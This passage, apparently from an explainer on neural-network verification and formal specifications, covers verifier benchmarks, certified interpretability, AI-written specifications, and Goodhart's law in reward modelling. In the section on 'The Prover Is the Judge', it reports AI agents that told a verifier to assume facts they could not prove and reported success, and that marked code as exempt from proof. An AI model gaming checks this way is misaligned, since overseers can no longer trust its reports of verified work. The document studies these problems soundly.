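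Keeping track of dependence matters more as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced linear bounds with intervals at some intermediate steps to save memory. This changed the final bounds by at most 5.64 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. The bounds remained sound, but bounds that loose rarely prove anything. Memory is also a practical limit. In their experiments, the slopes for individual neurons, rather than the weights, took up most of the memory during branch-and-bound.

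### From collision avoidance to image recognition

The classic test for these tools is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers, five inputs that describe the aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties to check. One is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

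The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 questions. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. A counterexample doesn't show whether the network or the property needs changing, so a person still has to examine those 47 cases.

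α,β-CROWN, which won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025 according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, won again in 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent. Participants propose the questions and vote on them, so this isn't an estimate for networks in general. The table gives some of its results.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
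|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all of the pixels change within set limits | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every colour value changes by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The label stays the same when every colour value changes by at most a set amount | None of 45 proved, 36 violated |
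| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around the encodings of some rephrased sentences gets the same label | 418 of 1,080 proved, 662 violated |

The tool proved every property it was asked to prove about VGG16 but only three-fifths of those for the vision transformers, even though VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The transformer is the architecture behind today's language models. Its attention mechanism multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input, and these products are hard to enclose between straight lines. The benchmark's designers had already cut the transformers down to two or three layers to make them manageable.

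Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. That may be real progress, but the people who proposed the questions had removed most of those with counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "holds" would also have scored close to 100 per cent. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the main track.

Mistakes like these matter because most verifiers don't produce a proof that a small kernel could check, so a user who accepts a verifier's answer that a property holds is trusting the whole program. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one for α,β-CROWN. The organisers hope to require proofs eventually.

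AI is making the tools easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner. But it mostly combines known techniques, and a faster implementation doesn't change the worst case.

### Language models

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They tried to certify that the model's most likely next token stays the same when each number in the embeddings changes by at most 0.002. They succeeded for 45 of 50 texts when they compared the top token with the other 19 of the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when they compared it with the full vocabulary.

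These certificates are not quite proofs. To carry the bounds through many layers, the method needs an estimate of its own approximation error. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that gives a safe value, but for the reported results they used a tighter estimate from sampling and doubled it. They looked for counterexamples in 450 cases across GPT-2 and a smaller model, and found none.

The small size of the certified region is a bigger limitation. A change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region contains no other text that a user could type, not even the same prompt with one word replaced.

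Zhang and colleagues tried to certify only which token a part of the second layer attends to most in a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. They succeeded in 41 per cent of cases, taking about 45 minutes per text. A search for counterexamples suggested that the property could hold in as many as 91 per cent of cases.

When Hatfield-Dodds said in 2024 that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about", he was thinking of models with a few billion parameters. His claim is too broad for weights in general, as VGG16 and ACAS Xu show, but it has held up well for language models. Two years later, the best results are for models less than a tenth of that size, and they prove almost nothing about what the model does with a new prompt.

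### Understanding a network to shorten the proof

Verifiers like α,β-CROWN check a network's properties without identifying the algorithm it has learned. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out that algorithm from the weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of understanding to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers they had trained to pick the largest number from a short list.

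Suppose a model takes a list of four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63. One way to prove its accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. The result is exact, but the length of the proof grows exponentially with the length of the list.

Now suppose someone has found out that the model attends mostly to the largest number and then copies it to the output. A proof can follow those steps:

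1. For each pair of numbers, show that the larger one gets more attention, by at least some margin. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs.
2. For each number, show that copying it raises the score of the right answer above every wrong one. That takes about 4,096 more comparisons.
3. Show that the attention left over for the smaller numbers is too weak to overturn the result.

This takes thousands of checks instead of millions, but it gives a looser bound, because the proof assumes the worst case at each step and those cases may never occur together. If step 3 fails for some lists, the proof has to count them as errors even if the model gets them right.

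Gross and colleagues compared many such proofs by their length and by how close their bounds came to the true accuracy. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and more faithful accounts of its mechanism gave tighter bounds. They identified noise as the obstacle. The weights deviate from the tidy algorithm in many small ways, with no pattern that a short proof could use, and the worst-case allowances for these deviations add up.

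In effect, interpretability supplies the invariants that seL4's developers got from their own design. Those invariants have to be correct, and an explanation that fits a few examples can fail on similar ones. Zhang and colleagues tested two parts of GPT-2's first layer, called attention heads, that earlier researchers had described as both spotting a repeated name. They used 60 sentences and allowed each number in the embeddings to change by 0.0005. One head provably kept its main target in all 60 sentences but the other did so in only one, so a proof that relied on both would have failed. Nobody has yet used a compact proof to show anything important about a large language model, and it is unclear whether large models have mechanisms tidy enough for such proofs.

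### Real numbers and rounded ones

Hatfield-Dodds's other technical objection is that verifiers treat a network's numbers as real numbers, when computers use floating-point numbers with limited precision. He thinks this makes the conclusions "completely irrelevant".

In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

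Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that many verification algorithms implicitly assume real arithmetic. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the organisers have run each counterexample on one fixed software set-up. A counterexample whose output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001 still earns its tool full points, but it no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. The organisers admit that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but does not make them valid on other machines.

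A proof in real arithmetic can still hold on the actual machine, so "irrelevant" is too strong. Suppose a verifier shows that, in real arithmetic, the score of the right label beats every other score by at least m throughout the region. If rounding can change that difference by at most η, and m is greater than η, the property also holds on the machine. Someone has to establish η, and also account for rounding in the verifier's own floating-point calculations. This can be done. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say that it is sound for floating-point numbers when it runs on an ordinary processor. That statement doesn't cover the graphics processor it uses for large networks. The objection is therefore strongest for large networks and for inputs close to a boundary, which is where an attacker would look.

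### Building systems that are easier to verify

The company in the password example can easily solve its problem by putting a short program between the model and the user that deletes the password from any output. A proof about that program requires no facts about the weights. The main reply to people who think verification is hopeless is that engineers can choose a system for which a proof exists, as the seL4 team did. The password filter works because a program can recognise the forbidden output from the text alone, so it does not help with a harm that depends on what happens after the user reads the answer.

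Developers can also train the network itself to be verifiable. One set of classifiers in the 2026 competition got 84 per cent of test images right, and a verifier could certify that they would still get 66 per cent right if colour values changed by up to 2/255. Requiring a classifier of the same design to withstand changes of 8/255 substantially reduced its performance, to about 57 per cent ordinary accuracy and about 35 per cent certified accuracy.

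*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theoretical result that every network has a similar one that can be verified with plain intervals, but the construction is likely to be exponentially large. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* warns that limiting how quickly a language model's outputs can change makes the model easier to certify but also blurs its attention mechanism, which has to pick out particular tokens sharply.

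A more promising idea is to train a second object that makes the proof easy. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a programme at the British research funder ARIA, expects that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. She proposes learned certificates, which AI searches for and a small trusted program checks. The standard example is a Lyapunov function V, which works like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step:

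V(next state) < V(current state).

If a system halves its distance x from the target at each step, V = x² works as a Lyapunov function because its next value is x²/4. For a neural controller, V can itself be a neural network. Checking that V decreases over one step from every state other than the target is enough, so nobody has to analyse the controller over a long run.

That check is still a neural network verification problem, so it takes little compute only if the networks are small. In one benchmark, a drone controller and its learned Lyapunov function form a combined network with 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 questions about it (68 hold and 12 fail), while the other tools found only some of the failures. But a small trained network approximates the drone's physics, so the certificate proves that the approximate drone is stable, and somebody has to validate the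 approximation separately.

### Small regions

Another benchmark tests whether learned safety certificates hold throughout a bounded state space, for control tasks with two to six variables. According to the paper that introduced it, this is unusual, because most benchmarks cover only part of the state space or a small neighbourhood around an example. In one test of object recognition for indoor robots, the neighbourhood covers camera movements of only around a hundredth of a millimetre.

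The usual property, local robustness, is that for an example x₀ with the correct label c,

every x within distance ε of x₀ gets the label c.

Better verifiers could handle a larger ε, but beyond some point nobody would want the property to hold. A large enough region around a picture of a stop sign includes pictures of other signs, and a classifier that called them all stop signs would be dangerous. So a large ε makes the specification too strong, and a small one makes it too weak because it leaves out most pictures of stop signs. People want every picture of a stop sign to get the right label, but they have no mathematical definition of such a picture. Seshia and colleagues made the same point about pedestrians.

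The sentence classifiers in the table show the same problem in language. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. To build the benchmark, researchers took each such question, generated rephrasings by program and with a language model, turned them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But the box leaves out any rephrasing that lies far from the generated ones, and it may include points that match no sentence in any language. For each of the 662 violations, the verifier found a point in the box that the classifier labels wrongly, but it can't determine whether a person could type a question that lands there.

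## Turning requirements into formal specifications

Ordinary programs are easier to specify than classifiers of pictures or questions, because people can often say exactly which outputs are right for which inputs. This lets researchers test specification and verification separately. They can give an AI model a correct specification and see whether it can write a program and prove it correct, or give it a request in English and see whether it can write the specification. Several groups did this in 2026 and found that models often wrote specifications that didn't match the request, even for problems the models could solve in ordinary code.

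### Four mistakes about a sorted list

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, took 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces and asked models to specify them for Verus, a verifier for programs in the language Rust. A specification of this kind has two parts. The precondition describes the inputs that the program has to handle, and the postcondition describes the acceptable outputs for each of them. A program meets the specification if

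for every input x that satisfies the precondition, the output for x satisfies the postcondition.

One example is a program that searches a sorted list for a number k. It should return the first position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k isn't in the list. Each part of the specification can be wrong in two ways.

| Mistake | Case that exposes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be strictly greater than the one before | It excludes the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Too weak |
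| The precondition checks only the length of the list | It admits the unsorted list [3, 2, 3] | Too strong |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | It rejects −1 in a search for 24, which isn't in the list | Too strong |
| The postcondition allows any position that holds k | It accepts position 3 for 20, which first occurs at position 1 | Too weak |

The first two effects may look the wrong way round. But if a precondition leaves out valid inputs, a program can return anything at all for those inputs and still pass, so the specification accepts bad programs. If it admits unsorted lists, an ordinary binary search can't pass, because it relies on the order of the numbers. (A slower program that looks at every number still can.)

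Agarwal and colleagues found such mistakes by turning each specification into code and running it on known cases, about 230 per problem on average. Some were official Codeforces tests, and others came from "hacks", inputs that competitors design to break each other's programs. When a hack works, the program gives a wrong answer, which a good specification should reject.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on every case for 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1 per cent. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 per cent instead of 57.8 if the test had used only valid inputs and correct outputs, leaving out the cases that a specification should reject.

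Misunderstanding the problem doesn't explain most of these failures. Agarwal and colleagues had test results for GPT-5.3-Codex's Python code on 187 of the problems it specified wrongly, and it had solved 153 of them. The model also reviewed its own specifications unreliably. When they asked it to review 191 that had failed a test, it approved 49, or 26 per cent.

These scores could be too low, because each model had a budget of only $2.50 per problem, or too high, because a specification can pass every test and still be wrong about an input nobody tried.

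### Bug reports from real projects

Competition problems come with careful statements of what counts as a right answer, but most bug reports don't. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to repair code from 12 open-source Python projects and hidden tests check whether the repair works. For each report, AI agents wrote a formal specification of the repaired behaviour, a program that meets it, and a proof.

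One of the reports concerns a plotting library that cuts off part of certain histograms, because it works out the limits of the plot from too few points. The specification for the repaired function requires that

- every point lies inside the box that the function returns, and
- each of the four sides of the box touches at least one point.

The first condition alone would be too weak, since a function that always returned an enormous box would satisfy it.

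Ma and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 reports, in a study dated September 2026. The ranges in the table cover three verification languages.

| What the agent received | Reports resolved, by the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The report | 85.0% |
| The report, a verifier, and an instruction to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The report and the places in the code to change | 88.2% |
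| The report, a verifier, and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The correct specification raised the average to 95.1 per cent, while the agent's own specifications did not raise it. About three of the ten points gained come from knowing where to make the change, which the correct specification also shows.

Being told what the developers wanted helped the agent pass the tests, so the remaining seven points don't show that writing requirements in mathematics helps. The agents that wrote the correct specifications had seen the developers' repair and the hidden tests, so they knew things that weren't in the report. In one report about the machine-learning library scikit-learn, for example, the user suggests capping a threshold at 1, but the developers set it to infinity and the hidden test requires that value. An agent that did as the user asked would fail. When Ma and colleagues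 supplied the requirements in structured English, the agent resolved 97.8 per cent of the reports, slightly more than with the formal versions.

The formal versions did better on behaviour that the tests don't cover. An AI auditor searched for inputs on which a patch that had passed the tests behaved differently from the developers' repair. For the unaided agent, the auditor found such inputs in 26.8 per cent of all 500 cases, or nearly a third of the patches that had passed. With the English requirements, the same kind of audit lowered the agent's score by 17.8 points. With the formal ones, requiring a proof as well lowered it by only 0.9. These two checks aren't quite comparable, because a proof covers every input and an audit covers only the inputs the auditor tries. A patch that differs from the developers' repair may also be a reasonable answer to a vague report.

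In a separate experiment, the agent had to write a specification and a small program showing that it could be met, but no patch. On average, 56 per cent of these specifications passed an audit by three AI reviewers. The most common fault, in 42.5 per cent of cases, was that the specification described only some of the functions that needed to change. In 13.1 per cent of cases, it was too strong for a function it did describe.

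Ma and colleagues also report that specifications failed the audit in 92 per cent of unresolved cases and 51 per cent of resolved ones. At first sight this contradicts the 56 per cent, because if at least half fail in both groups, fewer than half can pass overall. The two results concern different specifications. The second set comes from the runs in which the agent wrote a specification and a patch together. The agent resolved about 85 per cent of reports in those runs, so the overall failure rate was about

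0.85 × 51% + 0.15 × 92% ≈ 57%,

and only about 43 per cent passed. The agent seems to have written worse specifications when it also had a patch to produce.

Another result fits the idea that the agent's main fault was covering too little. When it knew which places to change, it resolved at least 91 per cent of the reports on average if it wrote its own specification, and 88.2 per cent if it wrote none. The 91 per cent figure comes from a single run, so the gain is tentative.

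### When the proof is harder

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, reached a different result with 1,006 competition problems, also in Rust and Verus. GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, wrote correct code for 97.5 per cent of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2 per cent. Given a correct specification and correct code, it wrote a valid proof for 13.8 per cent. It produced all three from the English description for 6.8 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 also did worse on proofs (12.5 per cent) than on specifications (27.2 per cent).

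These figures come from single attempts, without any feedback from the verifier. On a sample of 200 problems, Xie and colleagues let GPT-5.5 revise its proof in response to error messages, and its success rate rose from 14.5 per cent after one round to 48.5 per cent after ten. Claude Opus 4.8 could call the verifier throughout the SWE-Proof tests, and having to prove its repairs against its own specifications hardly changed its score. (Those proofs were also much easier, since the typical repair adds only four lines.)

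Feedback of this kind helps much less with specifications, because a verifier can't detect that a requirement has been left out. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested models on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. Each model had to write a specification, then write a program and prove that it met the specification. Across four models, 71 per cent of the programs passed the verifier, but only about 44 per cent passed it and also met a specification that covered the whole requirement. For Claude Sonnet 5, the best of the four, the figures were about 85 and 60 per cent. Error messages from the verifier helped DeepSeek V3.2 increase its verified C programs from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number that also met a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11.

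A fuller specification can also make the proof harder. Qian and colleagues tried a method that lists the requirements one by one before formalising them. For the model Kimi-K2.7-Code on the Rust problems, this method raised the share of requirements covered from 70 to 76 per cent, but the number of programs that passed the verifier fell from 91 to 60. So rewarding a model for every verified program gives it an incentive to write weak specifications.

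Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the scores are probably out of date, but the difference in feedback doesn't depend on the model. With a fixed specification, a model can keep revising its proof until the verifier accepts it, but detecting an error in the specification requires some other source of information.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified under Philipp's supervision, using GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8. The verifier accepted all 49,280 facts it had to check, but the software still contained faults.

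One was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Its several sizes differ in how many bits of a message they pack into each number. The agent's encoding routine always packed two bits, which is right for the smallest size and wrong for the larger ones. Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification; more exactly, the specification was much too weak. For this scheme, the agent had proved only that the code never fails while running, for instance by reading outside an array, and packing the wrong number of bits did not cause such a failure. The tests for the smallest size had all passed, but tests against published pairs of inputs and outputs for the larger sizes revealed the mistake.

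Another fault was in code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely. The agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Nobody had specified the formula, so no proof covered it, and the proofs succeeded despite the error. The opening exchange with another computer also succeeded, because it doesn't use those keys. The first encrypted message then failed against OpenSSH, a widely used, independently written implementation.

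The agents also found ways around the verifier. When one of them couldn't prove certain facts about another encryption scheme, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. Philipp caught this by reading the code and forbade it. An agent later marked many pieces of code as exempt from proof. He couldn't ban that outright, because some code, such as code that handles network connections, has to be exempt.

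People can get mathematical statements wrong too. In late November 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for number 124 in an online collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem takes several different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, each at least 3, such that

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power of each number used at most once.

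The difficulty depends on whether the sum may include 1, which is the zeroth power of every number. If it may, there is a short proof:

1. List all the powers in order of size, and let x be any power on the list.
2. For each d, the powers of d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. By the condition on the numbers d₁ to dᵣ, all the powers smaller than x therefore add up to at least x − 1.
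4. So no power on the list is ever too large for the earlier ones to fill the gap below it, and every positive whole number is a sum of the required kind.

Aristotle proved this version. In 1996, Erdős and three co-authors published a version that excludes 1, which makes step 3 fail. With 3, 4 and 7, for example, 5 and 6 can't be made. That version is much harder, and it was still open when Aristotle's proof appeared. Erdős had also posed the question elsewhere without clearly excluding 1, so it isn't certain which version he meant there. Lean's kernel correctly accepted the proof, but people who read that an AI had solved the problem could easily think it had proved the 1996 conjecture.

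### How people test a specification

The most direct way to test a specification is to try it on a program known to be wrong. For the bug reports, Ma and colleagues already had such programs, so they required each specification to reject the buggy version and accept the repaired one. Passing this test shows that the specification excludes the reported bug, but a different bug might still get through.

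Mutation testing looks for other bugs in a specification by making small changes to a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", and checking that the specification rejects the result. The specifications that Ma and colleagues built rejected 99.2 per cent of 25,457 altered programs. When an altered program still passes, the specification may have a gap or the change may not matter, so a person has to check which it is.

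It is also possible to alter the outputs instead of the program. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, give the example of a function that should return "true" if a list is a sorted list that someone has rotated, as [3, 1, 2] is. A draft specification required that

if the result is "true", then the list is a rotated sorted list.

For the input [1, 2, 3], the right answer is "true". The test changes it to "false", and the specification accepts that too, because it puts no condition on the answer "false". A function that always returned "false" would pass. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes the specification.

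Feng and colleagues ran this kind of test on two published benchmarks for verified programming. With some help from an AI prover, they found faults in 16 of the 189 specifications in VERINA. In CLEVER they found 18 faults among 161 problems, one of them in a program rather than a specification. Most of the faulty specifications were too weak. The tests alone found 13 of the VERINA faults in nine minutes. Specialists had built both benchmarks for others to measure AI systems, so these errors had also affected other people's results.

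Similarly, after experts had reviewed the specifications in Xie and colleagues' own benchmark, tests with altered outputs exposed 60 postconditions that were too weak. One, for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

People are therefore an imperfect standard for judging AI systems. Feng and colleagues also built a specification writer, which they ran with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It made 5 errors in 188 VERINA problems, a lower rate than in the benchmark's own specifications. The problems were small textbook tasks, and the system tested and revised its drafts. Three of the errors went undetected because the model had also written the test cases, which happened to satisfy the mistaken conditions.

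Another method is to have someone try to defeat the specification, either with a bad program that passes or a good one that fails. Ma and colleagues used AI auditors for this and ran every program the auditors produced through the verifier, so a successful attack didn't depend on an auditor's opinion. An auditor that finds nothing gives weaker evidence. In a check of the method, three independent reviews by a stronger model mostly agreed with each other, but reviews by one model can all miss the same errors.

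People still have to read the specification. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that this is the best use of their time once a proof assistant checks the proofs. This saves less reading for software than for Fermat's Last Theorem, because a program's specification can be about as long as its code. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program has 33. In the Python part of SWE-Proof, specifications average 29 lines and programs average 21. Readers also have to notice what the specification omits, which is harder than spotting an error in what it includes.

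### Why no test can prove a match with intent

Let S be the set of input–output pairs that a specification accepts, and I the set that its authors would accept. The specification is faithful if S = I. We can test this one pair at a time by asking somebody whether the pair belongs to I and comparing the answer with S.

Unless people test every possible input, more than one specification will match the input-output pairs they checked. For example, if a function answers "yes" or "no" for each of 100 possible inputs, and someone has settled the right answer for 90 of them, then 1,024 (2¹⁰) different functions still fit. Most programs have far more possible inputs than anyone could test, so tests can reveal mistakes but can't rule them out.

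Proofs get around this problem for programs, because a program and its specification are both mathematical objects. But to prove that S = I, someone would first have to write I down in mathematics, which would create a second specification. A proof that the two specifications agree would not show that either is what people wanted, as with the two definitions of "sorted" in the Princeton chapter. Ma and colleagues accept this limit for their benchmark, where they take the bug report, the developers' repair and the tests as evidence of intent, although these sources conflict in the scikit-learn case.

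Even this argument assumes that I exists and is only hard to describe. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from a company that does formal verification for clients, denies this for most software. Compilers, microkernels and cryptographic libraries have a clear boundary, simple mathematics behind them and broad agreement about what they should do. The essay calls verifying them "merely expensive". Web browsers and word processors are different. Clients often reply that they have never thought about it when the author asks whether their system should allow some behaviour. They may also have a 7,000-page requirements document that the system contradicts in ways that don't bother them.

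The essay's main example is PDF, a document format with a published standard, a body that maintains it, and many working programs. Users tend to blame the software when a file won't open, so every PDF reader tries to repair faulty files, each a little differently. In a large collection that Galois studied, some files clearly followed the standard and some were clearly malicious, but most were neither, and nobody could say whether a PDF reader should accept them. After several years of work, the company had a formal specification that matched neither what existing PDF readers do nor what people think they should do.

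In SWE-Proof, Ma and colleagues obtained a formal specification for each of the 500 bug reports, and for 242 of 266 larger tasks from a second benchmark in every language they tried. Each specification covers only the functions that one repair changes, and the agents wrote it after the developers had decided what the repair should do. The results suggest that people can specify a small part of a large system once somebody has made that decision, which does not clearly count against Galois.

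Galois also accepts that partial specifications are useful. The Rust compiler guarantees that ordinary Rust programs are free of memory errors, whatever else they do, and that guarantee is useful for a browser even without a complete specification of the browser. Philipp's encoding routine had this kind of guarantee, which held even though the routine packed the wrong number of bits.

Specifying the rest of a system like a PDF reader would take more than better tools for writing specifications. Somebody would also have to decide which faulty files the program should refuse, and persuade the makers of other PDF readers to refuse them too. Galois expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will soon verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck on decisions like this one.

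## Stating what it means for an AI to be aligned

Somebody who wants to specify a PDF reader can at least list the decisions its makers have to take. For an aligned AI system it is hard even to draw up the list. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a system "acts as its overseers would want". A first attempt at writing this down might be

for every situation s, and every action a that the system takes in s, the overseers would approve of a if they knew its consequences.

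This specification has the same form as the one for sorting, but none of its main terms has a definition that a program could check. "Would approve" refers to the overseers' values, which nobody has written down, and to a judgement they haven't made. "Consequences" covers everything that happens afterwards, anywhere in the world. The overseers also care about whether people are healthy, free or deceived, and these concepts have no agreed mathematical definition. In the sorting specification, "in ascending order" needed only "less than or equal to", which mathematicians had defined long before anyone wrote a sorting program.

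One way around this is to specify something measurable that usually goes along with what people want, such as a good rating from a human judge.

### Proxies and exact concepts

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why he expects such substitutes to fail. He imagines people labeling actions and outcomes as good or bad, and developers training an AI to pursue the ones labeled good. Some labels will be wrong, because people can mistake a bad outcome for a good one. The AI may also learn a goal that matches the labels during training but not elsewhere. These problems may not be serious at first, since most things that look good to people are good. They become serious when a powerful system searches hard for whatever would be labeled good.

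This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Wentworth illustrates it with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones, and when they rewarded total weight, it made lumps of steel.

He doesn't think every measure has to fail like this. Suppose engineers want a device not to leak secrets through its radio signals, and they make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the secret. That isn't enough. For example, let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the device leak Y = X². X and X × Y both average zero, so the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper who receives 0 knows that X is 0. The engineers should have required zero mutual information, which means that

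P(X = x | Y = y) = P(X = x) for every x and y.

If this holds, even the cleverest eavesdropper cannot improve their guess about X by any calculation on Y. Wentworth calls a definition that withstands this much pressure the "True Name" of a concept.

A True Name is close to what a faithful specification would be, and his argument explains why a nearly faithful one may not be enough. A programmer trying to sort a list won't look for the empty-list loophole, but a system that searches through millions of programs for one that passes may well find it, since the empty-list program is also the shortest. But a verifier can't always use even an exact definition. For example, "what the overseers would approve after a thousand years of reflection" might be exactly right, but no program could evaluate it.

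Wentworth acknowledges that shops now sell good nails, thanks to competition and reputation, and that nobody had to define a good nail first. He replies that people might also stumble on a way to align AI, but that without an exact definition they wouldn't know if they had failed until it was too late. This reply depends on failures being hard to see or reverse. A carpenter notices a bad nail at once and can buy the next box elsewhere. If people could notice and correct an AI system's failures as easily, a rough specification that they kept improving might be good enough.

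Wentworth also doesn't assume that human values have a True Name. He thinks it might be enough to find one for a substitute, such as "do what I mean" or corrigibility, which is roughly a system's tendency to let people correct it.

### What a flawed score is worth

How much a proxy loses under pressure depends on what its errors are like. Let V be the true value of a plan and let U be the score that a judge or a specification gives it, with

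U = V + N,

where N is the error. Suppose first that V and N are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. V and N then play identical roles in the sum, so anyone who knows only U should expect the same amount of each. The two expected amounts add up to U, so

E[V | U] = U/2.

A plan that scores 6 is worth 3 on average. If a system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 random plans, that plan scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3, while the best plan in the set is worth about 3.2. With a million plans, the highest-scoring plan scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4, while the best is worth about 4.9. Searching more plans widens the gap between the chosen plan's score and its worth, but still produces better plans.

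This changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if V and N are independent, N is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than usual, and V has sufficiently lighter tails, then

E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows.

A plan chosen for an extremely high score is worth no more on average than one chosen at random. The table shows this when V is standard normal, as before, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1.

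| Required score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| At least 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| At least 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

A plan can score 10 because it is extremely good or because the judge has made a very large mistake. With the heavy-tailed error, a mistake of at least 10 happens once in 1,000 cases, whereas a V of at least 10 happens about once in 10²³. Nearly all plans that score this high are therefore ordinary plans that the judge has badly overrated.

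Checking the proxy in the usual way, by how well its score correlates with value across all plans, would not reveal this. The correlation is 0.76 with the heavy-tailed error and 0.71 with the normal one, so the proxy that fails looks slightly better.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a goal that can't exceed a fixed maximum. If the error follows a power law, like the one in the table, higher scores go with lower true values beyond some point. They call this the strong form of Goodhart's law; in the weak form, further optimisation is merely useless. As a rough guide, they calculate that if the correlation between score and true value is 0.99, selection shouldn't be narrower than the top 14 per cent, and that safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

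Developers of chatbots face a version of this problem. They train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is meant to keep the chatbot where the scores are reliable. Kwa and colleagues showed that the penalty can't be relied on to do this if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. If the reward model overrates an answer by a million points, giving that answer once in a million replies is enough to raise the average score by one point. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, such answers were not very rare in the original model, so making them slightly more common adds almost nothing to the penalty.

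They then examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. Their theorem for light-tailed errors is reassuring. If the errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the expected true value grow without limit.

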